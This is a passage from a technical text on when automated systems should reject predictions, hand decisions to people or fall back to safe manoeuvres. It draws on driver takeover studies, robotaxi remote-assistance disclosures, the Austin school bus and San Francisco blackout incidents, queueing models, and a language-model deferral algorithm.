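Because of these difficulties, some designers avoid assigning a penalty to rejection. Franc and colleagues point out that this penalty is particularly hard to set when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as injuries and lost minutes. They compare Chow's rule, which uses such a penalty, with two alternatives. One accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping their average loss below a limit. The other sets a minimum share of predictions that the system must accept and minimizes the average loss on those it accepts.

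A limit on the share of rejections suits a system whose operators can handle only a certain number of queries. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives this reason for the limit and notes that Chow analysed it in 1957, alongside the version with a fixed cost. If the operators can handle 60 queries an hour, the vehicles can send them the 60 most doubtful cases without knowing the cost of each query. The limit does not guarantee safety, because the 61st case may also be dangerous, and the vehicle still needs a fallback for it.

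Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts a prediction if its expected loss is below a threshold, rejects it if the loss is above, and may have to choose at random if the two are equal. A designer who sets a limit is therefore also setting the expected loss above which the system rejects a prediction, perhaps without noticing.

This trade-off can be far from what the designer intended. Suppose 90% of the vehicle's predictions have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 8% have a 1% chance and 2% have a 10% chance. The designer requires that at most 0.2% of accepted predictions be wrong. If the vehicle accepts only the first two groups, the error rate is 0.17%, which is below the limit. To accept as many predictions as possible, the optimal rule therefore also accepts about 13% of the riskiest group, chosen at random. Each of these predictions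 has an expected loss of 100, five times the loss from using the fallback.

The average meets the limit because thousands of easy predictions in empty aisles offset a few very risky ones. Chow's rule, with its 2% threshold, would have rejected the whole risky group. A safety limit should therefore apply to each decision, or at least to each type of situation, rather than to the daily average.

Scerri and colleagues included limits of this kind in their cost model. Users could forbid or require an action or a state. Some told their assistants never to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others required the assistant to ask them in certain situations. The researchers gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite cost, which rules out anything like the earlier series of 50 postponements. The algorithm then looked for the best plan that obeyed all the limits.

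These limits also affect earlier decisions. If every action in some state is forbidden, the agent must avoid any action that might lead to that state. The fallback-safe controller in the previous section applied the same backward reasoning to the drone's road and the vehicle's forklift lane.

Fixed limits also have drawbacks. Suppose a strict limit causes 50 unnecessary fallbacks a day, at a cost of 20 units each. The total is 1,000 units a day, so on cost alone the limit is worthwhile only if it prevents a collision every day. Designers may still want it if a collision could kill someone, but knowing the cost may lead them to look for a limit that prevents the same accidents with fewer stops. Limits can also contradict each other, as the two speed limits in the forklift lane did.

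The two approaches work best in sequence. Engineers can first exclude the actions that could lead to a severe loss, then compare the expected losses of those that remain. In the warehouse, the agreement rule could cap the vehicle's speed whatever the network predicts or the operator answers. If the operator then wrongly reported a clear aisle, the vehicle would scrape a pallet instead of colliding at full speed. If this reduces L from 1,000 to 50, the expected loss from asking in the quiet aisle is 1 + 5 + 0.5 = 6.5 units.

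The decision also becomes much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If L is twice as high as the engineers thought, asking costs 7 units, and if the operator is wrong 3% of the time instead of 1%, it costs 7.5. Both are far below the 20 units for the fallback. The warehouse can also improve its estimate of L by counting scraped pallets, which are common enough for this, while serious collisions are too rare.

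## How quickly and how reliably people answer

The cost comparison above used invented numbers for a warehouse operator, who was assumed to take 10 s on average to answer and to be wrong 1% of the time. Researchers have often measured how fast drivers take back control of an automated car, but there is much less evidence on people who answer remotely. Most of that evidence comes from companies describing their own operations.

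### The parts of an answer

An operator's answer passes through several steps, and the 10 s might divide up like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending the image to the control room | 0.2 s |
| Assigning the query to a free operator | 2.0 s |
| Understanding the scene | 5.0 s |
| Deciding and entering the answer | 2.5 s |
| Sending the answer to the vehicle | 0.2 s |
| Checking that the answer still fits | 0.1 s |

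Network latency is the time data take to travel, here 0.4 s for the round trip. Halving this latency would save 0.2 s, while a clearer display that let the operator understand the scene in 4 s instead of 5 s would save 1 s.

The last step is necessary because the scene can change while the operator is thinking. If the operator judges a single photograph, the information is 10 s old when the vehicle acts on the answer, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s has covered 14 m. With live video, the operator can look again just before pressing the key. If that last look comes 0.5 s before the answer is sent, the information is only 1 s old, although the vehicle has waited 10 s. An answer therefore needs an expiry time, as a held speed does, and the vehicle has to compare the answer with fresh sensor readings before moving.

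### Drivers who have to take over

A driver in the vehicle can respond without a network connection and doesn't have to be assigned to the task, but may be looking at a phone. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a takeover as a series of stages in which the driver notices the request, makes sense of it, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The paper collects 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all using driving simulators.

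*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that 520 such results averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. It also reports 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, averaging 1.14 s. Liang and colleagues warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

Much of the range comes from differences in urgency. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 s on average. In another, participants given a 60 s countdown took 19.8 s. An earlier review found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 s of warning. Drivers evidently use some of the extra time, so those with long takeover times may have been able to react faster.

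The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning a few are much longer than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed quantities, this ratio and the mean are enough to estimate the slowest times. With a mean of 2.72 s, one driver in 20 would need more than 5.3 s and one in 100 more than 7.4 s.

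On the same assumptions, only about 5% of drivers would take over within the warehouse vehicle's 1.1 s. The exponential model gave twice that share for much slower operators.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of delay by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study, correlating conditions with takeover times across studies, and combining both in a single statistical model. In all three analyses, drivers took longer when they were using a handheld device or doing a visual task. They took less time when the situation was urgent, when they had practiced earlier in the same experiment, or when they could hear or feel the request. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

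*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* reports that drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel about 1.3 s after a takeover request, while those with another task took 1.9 to 2.6 s on average. The distraction still had an effect after drivers had taken the wheel. The car had begun to drift before the request, and all groups let it drift about equally far, but drivers without a task brought it back to a safe position in 4.16 s, compared with 4.74 s for those who had been watching videos and 4.96 s for those who had been reading news.

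Drivers can take over quickly but drive poorly afterwards. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 s of warning but most safely with 7 s. In another study, drivers understood the traffic around them best with 16 to 30 s of warning. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review, links fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation to how well people drive after taking over.

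According to Liang and colleagues, results improve once the warning exceeds the time a driver needs to take over, but get worse if it is far too long, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, though they acknowledge that this approach needs more research. The prediction would also have to work for the slowest drivers.

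*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two vehicles in which the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver who relied on that request would almost certainly have responded too late.

Martens and Zhang, two members of the meta-analysis team, list further limits in their 2020 lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and nearly all the studies used cars, with few on trucks. Martens and Zhang also point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so the average takeover time gives little information about them.

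### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane and distance automatically while the driver does something else. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over (a "transition demand"). The demand must become more insistent after at most 4 s, and the system must keep driving in the meantime, although it may slow down.

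If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 s after the start of the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in those 10 s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 s and 163 m, so the car has to drive safely without help for 19 s and more than half a kilometre. When the system can predict where it will reach its limit, such as the end of a suitable stretch of road, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if nobody responds.

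In the terms used earlier, the demand is a human query, continued driving is the hold action, and the manoeuvre is the fallback after a timeout. The log-normal estimate is that about one driver in 600 would take longer than 10 s. This estimate is unreliable so far into the tail and does not cover drivers who have fallen asleep. The regulation partly deals with sleeping drivers by requiring the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.

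The regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, because a driver who has just looked up from a screen could not do so in time.

### What the robotaxi companies disclosed

Driverless cars and trucks have nobody on board to take over, so they send their queries to remote assistants. These assistants give information or advice, and the automated system continues to drive. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works.

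Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, stated the design principle most clearly. The company's reply, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora has set a safety requirement that the lack of a response from an assistant, for whatever reason, should not affect a truck's safety. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Engineers can then treat a slow answer as a loss of time instead of a danger, provided that the truck can find a safe place by itself.

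Motional describes a similar sequence for its robotaxis. A vehicle in an ambiguous situation first makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and then requests help. Most of these exchanges happen while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. If the remote staff cannot solve the problem, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

Markey's office published the companies' latencies in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the letters and follow-up questions:

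| Company | One-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Waymo's figures are medians, as the company states in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so half of its messages take longer.

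Markey asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act on that person's input. The first interval includes the wait for a free assistant. The latencies in the table do not measure either interval because they cover only transmission, which took 0.4 s out of 10 s in the warehouse example.

Waymo's letter distinguishes network delay from total response time. It describes the average time from a request to the delivery of advice, including transmission in both directions and the assistant's review, as "a matter of seconds". If that means 5 s, the network accounts for about 0.3 s of it when the assistant is in the US and 0.5 s when the assistant is abroad. Waymo gives neither an exact average nor a worst case, although the slowest answers determine how long a vehicle may have to wait.

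Waymo also writes that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. A vehicle may ask as soon as it is in doubt, and a few more seconds of driving or waiting often resolve the doubt. The vehicle therefore loses little by asking early, but the recorded response times can be misleading. Suppose that operators would take 10 s on average and the vehicle resolves its doubts after 5 s on average, both with exponential distributions. The vehicle then resolves two-thirds of the requests first, and the answers that do arrive take only 3.3 s on average, because the vehicle has withdrawn most of the queries that would have taken longer. If Waymo's average includes only delivered answers, it may understate how long its assistants need to answer.

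Several companies also described how they deal with outdated answers. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and its vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Zoox says a robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant was working from outdated information. Waymo cites a video in which a vehicle delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path.

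Remote driving is much more sensitive to latency, because the person has to correct the steering continuously. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4 m in 300 ms. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described remote driving as a last resort in its service. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car travels 1.3 m in 300 ms. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

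### Markey's criticisms

Markey's office criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help. May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and that the companies' figures are not comparable. Waymo called the data a trade secret and argued that the number of requests means little because its vehicles resolve most of them alone. But Markey had also asked what share of requests led a person to change the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude requests that vehicles resolve alone, so it would be a better measure of how much they depend on people.

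The report also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. It warns of slower connections, weaker legal protection for data, and unfamiliarity with American traffic rules. Waymo answers that it trains these assistants in local US road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the US. It adds that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency.

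Markey's office counters that Waymo's own latency is two-thirds higher from abroad. That is correct, but the difference is 0.1 s in each direction, which matters little when a stationary vehicle is waiting several seconds for an answer. An assistant's ability to understand unfamiliar American road signs could matter much more, but neither the letter nor the report compares the error rates of the two groups.

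The report also criticises the wide range of latencies and warns that 500 ms may be too slow in a dangerous situation. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a latency limit for remote assistance. The companies reply that their vehicles avoid collisions without waiting for advice. Waymo's cars, for example, are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it.

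Markey's office argues that the vehicles depend on people because they pull over when the connection fails. They may well need people to finish a trip, but that is different from needing them to avoid a crash. The report's stronger point is that pulling over assumes a vehicle can always reach a safe place unaided. Neither side presents independent measurements.

Its last criticism concerns the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The evidence against it is an incident in Austin, Texas.

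### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, which require traffic in both directions to wait. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

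An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

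The car's hold action was correct, but the assistant's answer led the car to commit a violation. Without a query, or with a slower assistant, the car might have waited until the bus folded in its arms. The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, a much more serious mistake than a wrong "Yes", which would have delayed the empty car by perhaps half a minute.

The cost model in the previous section used the same error rate for every answer, which is too simple for this case. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and the assistant is wrong 2% of the time whichever answer is correct. The signals are active in 900 of 1,000 such situations, and the assistant wrongly answers "No" in 18 of them. In the other 100, the assistant correctly answers "No" 98 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is 18/116, or about 16%, so one answer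 from an assistant who is right 98% of the time is not reliable enough to release the car.

A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the chance to about 0.4% if the two made mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if both saw the same unclear image. A second camera angle might provide better evidence, as might waiting until the stop arms fold in or the bus moves away.

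The car in Austin had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, because it had asked for a fact that it evidently could not settle alone. The companies' examples of rejection mostly concern physical conflicts, such as a cyclist in a proposed path, which the car can detect with its own sensors. A vehicle can guard against bad advice only where it has other evidence or a rule that the answer cannot override. Engineers could, for example, require the car to stay where it is as long as its own estimate of the probability that a stop arm is extended remains above a low threshold.

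Such a rule would sometimes keep the car waiting behind an ordinary bus, and people still need to be able to release vehicles in many other cases. But a reply that keeps a vehicle stopped needs much less checking than one that releases it. The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two facts, so a "No" does not show which one the assistant meant. Two separate questions, each with a "cannot tell" option, would have made a mistake easier to notice.

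Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection played a part. According to the NTSB, the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the answer did not come from Waymo's overseas staff. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove away. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No".

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board had published no final report by early November 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the investigation's likely duration at 12 to 14 months from January. Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, expects 12 to 24 months. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he also notes that the board can only make recommendations, while the road-safety regulator NHTSA can order recalls.

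NHTSA went further on 9 November 2026, when it announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had updated its software by November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, but most of the incidents happened after the update. The company replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. These accounts do not show how many of the incidents involved a remote assistant, so the wrong answer in Austin may be one of several causes.

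### Vigilance and automation bias

People also become less reliable when they watch for rare events. In a 1948 study by Norman Mackworth, observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Waymo's assistants avoid this problem because they do not watch vehicles continuously, but they have to understand a new scene whenever a query arrives.

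People are more likely to miss an object when it is rare, even if they answer separate queries. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If most of the warehouse's queries concern plastic bags and empty aisles, its operators may similarly overlook the occasional real pallet. An oversensitive monitor's false alarms therefore take up the operators' time and make their answers worse.

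Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it properly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to announce. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments they knew to be reliable.

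Remote assistance can lead to the same mistake. At May Mobility and Motional, a vehicle can propose a plan for the remote assistant to approve. This saves time because the assistant doesn't have to draw a path, but the approval may add little as a check on the plan.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle suggests an answer that is wrong 5% of the time. The operator accepts the suggestion unread in 30% of cases, and otherwise checks the image and is wrong 1% of the time. The operator's error rate is then 0.7% when the suggestion is right and 30.7% when it is wrong. The overall error rate is 2.2%, which still looks low. In the quiet aisle, however, that rate would raise the expected loss of asking from 16 to 28 units, above the 20 units for the fallback.

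Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that the bias affects both experts and beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Changing the query may help more. The vehicle could withhold its suggestion until the operator has answered, then ask a second person if the answer and the suggestion differ. The warehouse could also mix in test queries with known answers, including some with a wrong suggestion. This would measure the 30.7% directly, whereas a random check of ordinary queries would mostly miss it.

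Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time and withdraws their certification after mistakes, and Tesla audits a random selection of cases, but their letters give no error rates. Working conditions differ between companies. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how much these differences affect the answers.

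## When many systems ask at once

So far, the comparison of fallback and query has involved one vehicle and one operator. Suppose the warehouse has 20 vehicles that each ask for help once every ten minutes on average, and one operator who takes 10 s per query. The operator then receives an average of two queries a minute and is busy a third of the time. If the vehicles ask independently, the chance of 20 queries in the same minute is less than one in ten trillion.

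When the warehouse switches to yellow lamps, as in the section on detection, all 20 monitors raise an alarm and all 20 vehicles send a query at once. This happens because the vehicles run the same software, trained on the same images, and drive in the same building, so an outlier for one is an outlier for all. The average wait for an answer is 105 s, and the last vehicle waits 200 s.

A manager can't predict this from the average workload. The desk handles about 86,000 queries in a month of continuous operation, and the first minute under the new lamps adds only 20. Staffing for the average, or even for an ordinary busy minute, will be enough until every vehicle stops at once.

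### The San Francisco power cut

A power outage in San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025, was a shared cause of this kind for Waymo's robotaxis. According to Fortune (2025), a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a large part of the city.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may still ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in a burst and the assistants fell behind.

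Waymo (2026) gave the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Cars that had asked waited for a reply, some of them at the intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

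City records show trouble much earlier. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed together with its emergency services, describes three cases in which Waymo cars held up the fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to make room for other units.
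- At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of them. At 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher who wanted the car removed was still on hold with Waymo.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was a second queue, and the same event had overloaded it. The city had seen signs of this weakness in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during an emergency without getting an effective response.

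The power cut also increased the harm each stopped car could do. The 911 centre received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. A stopped car was therefore more likely to block an ambulance than on a quiet evening.

The problem continued for a while after the suspension. The city identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to cross dark intersections to reach a parking place or a depot. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Sam Cooper later told the city's supervisors that the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations.

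### Counting the stranded cars

At a conference with the commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo said its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but it withheld the number of stops as confidential. It released the figure three weeks later in its filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 s in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

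Some accounts of the supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026 counted these stops as separate cars. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood correctly quoted 1,593 stoppages, but the summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also refers to more than 1,500. Only 829 cars were there, an average of 1.9 stops per car, so some must have stopped more than once. A Waymo spokesperson's figures for The Voice of San Francisco also imply this.

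The count is a poor measure of the backlog. According to Waymo, it includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stopped vehicles, and it excludes waits of less than two minutes. It also omits durations, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, which would have been a more useful figure.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 in which someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, two of them by first responders. Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved a car, and thinks busy crews left others unrecorded.

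### Changes and later recalls

Waymo staff can now mark a region as without power, and cars there need fewer confirmations. An internal alert now reports any sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so the company can react sooner. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further, set up a triage system for urgent problems and improved its staffing for major incidents, though it would not say by how many people. Its representatives would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into the cars' software.

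From 1 July 2026, California law AB 1777 requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, with exercises to test them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University also sees the outage as a reason to regulate remote assistance.

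Several recalls followed in 2026, though the published accounts do not connect any of them with the request queue. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after 13 had entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Like a power cut, a storm or roadworks can affect many cars at once. But nothing prompts a car to request help with a hazard it fails to recognise, so a short queue does not prove that a fleet is handling hazards safely.

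The recall closest to the events of December came in November 2026 and concerned intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* points out that power cuts are one common reason for officers to do this. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the recall filing, 26E087000, which covers 4,488 vehicles. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

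Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Neither account mentions a remote assistant. The car may have decided by itself that it could go, or it may have asked someone first, so the crash is not evidence for or against remote assistance. A simple remedy for the mistake is to keep an instruction to stop in force until somebody withdraws it, even if the officer is no longer visible.

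### A queue with 70 assistants

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. (Reports of the March hearing give 70 as the total that Waymo employs, but the letter's figure includes only those on duty.) That is about 43 cars per assistant. This can work because an assistant helps a car for a few seconds and then returns to a common pool.

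All other numbers in this calculation are assumptions. Suppose each request takes an assistant 20 s, so 70 assistants can answer 3.5 requests a second. On an ordinary day, each of 3,000 cars sends a request 30 minutes after its last one was answered. Together, the cars send about 1.6 requests a second, which keeps 33 of the 70 assistants busy.

Now a power cut affects 1,000 cars, and each sends a new request 3 minutes after its last answer. If every answer took 20 s, each car would send a request every 200 s and the assistants would receive five a second, more than the 3.5 they can handle. A queue builds up, but it stops growing because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another request. The queue settles when the cars together send 3.5 requests a second, which is one per car every 1000/3.5 = 286 s. Each car drives for 180 s of this time, so it waits about 106 s for its answer.

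In general, if N cars each drive for Z seconds between an answer and the next request, and the assistants can answer C requests a second, then in an overloaded queue

answer time ≈ N/C − Z

With C = 3.5 and Z = 180 s, this gives:

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per second if answers took 20 s | Answer time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | about 20 s | 50 |
| 829 | 4.1 | 57 s | 199 |
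| 1,000 | 5.0 | 106 s | 370 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | 249 s | 870 |
| 3,000 | 15.0 | 677 s | 2,370 |

The queue forms quite suddenly at about 700 cars. Below that number, the assistants keep up, apart from short random delays. Above it, they can keep only 630 cars moving, and each additional car increases the number standing still by one.

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the answer time. For 1,000 cars, it rises from 106 s to 249 s if confused intersections take 30 s to judge instead of 20 s, or to 166 s if blocked streets make the cars ask again after 2 minutes instead of 3. A jam can therefore make itself worse, because cars waiting for answers block others, which then ask for help too.

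The delay also spreads to other cities if all cars share the same assistants. Suppose each of the remaining 2,000 cars still sends a query 30 minutes after its last answer. The answer time then settles at about 220 s for every car in the fleet, including one in Phoenix that sends a simple query about a parked lorry.

Waymo has published neither its request rate nor the time its assistants take, so this calculation does not reconstruct what happened on 20 December. But Waymo's figures suggest that the real system handled far fewer requests than the model allows. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place between 5 and 6 p.m., and each had needed one confirmation, the cars would have sent 1.9 requests a second. Seventy assistants doing nothing else could have answered them at 20 s each. Either fewer assistants were available for these questions, the answers took much longer, the cars sent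 many other requests, or the system distributed the work badly.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, within days of the outage. He has seen companies in the industry without adequate systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when these exceed capacity, and warns that poor management can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He labels this as speculation, and also speculates that the power cut might have disrupted the wireless network or that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made. Waymo's later account of a backlog is consistent with an overloaded queue but does not show how the company managed it. Phil Koopman, the safety researcher quoted earlier on the school-bus inquiry, also saw an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo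 Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

### Deferring to a busy expert

A car that joins the queue also delays the cars behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out when a system should still ask under these conditions. The system it studies is a language model that can answer each question itself or defer it to a pool of human experts.

In every round, the system knows two things, the number of queries b already in the queue and the model's confidence level for the new answer. Together these form the state. The system then either accepts the model's answer or defers the query, and it pays up to three costs:

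- c_hold for each query in the queue, in every round
- c_exp for each query that it defers
- c_e for each wrong answer that it accepts

If h is the share of correct answers at the given confidence level, the best policy is to defer when

c_e · (1 − h) > M(b)

The left side is the expected loss from accepting the answer. M(b), the marginal cost of deferral, is c_exp plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one more query to the queue. It also depends on how many rounds remain. The rule resembles Chow's, except that the cost of rejecting a prediction changes with the queue.

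In their experiments, Saketos and colleagues set c_e to 1, c_exp to 0.25 and c_hold to 0.03, and the experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. By their formulas, the system should defer the last query of a run if the model's accuracy is below 69% when the queue is empty, 44% when three queries are waiting, and 9% when seven are waiting. Earlier in a run, a deferred query can also delay later ones, and the threshold never exceeds 69%.

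The same reasoning applies in the warehouse. In the quiet aisle of the earlier cost model, asking a free operator cost 16 units and the fallback cost 20. If one query is ahead, the vehicle waits another 10 s at 0.5 units a second, which raises the cost of asking to 21, so it should use its fallback. Even when the operator is free, a vehicle should not ask if its query is likely to delay another vehicle by 10 s, because asking would save it 4 units but cost the other vehicle 5.

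At first h is unknown, and the system gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the query and an expert handles it. After a few lucky answers at some confidence level, it could stop deferring those queries and never get the feedback needed to correct its estimate. KL-PBD, the algorithm Saketos and colleagues propose, therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. Its regret is the extra loss compared with a policy given the true accuracies from the start. Over T rounds with K confidence levels, the regret grows at worst roughly with √(KT), and only with the logarithm of T if the accuracies are clearly separate from the thresholds.

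They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions, with two language models. The model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. In all six combinations, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD had the lowest regret. On the medical questions, agreement predicted correctness poorly. Even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller. A system that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best method on those questions, but did about as well as the standard KL-PBD on the mathematics problems.

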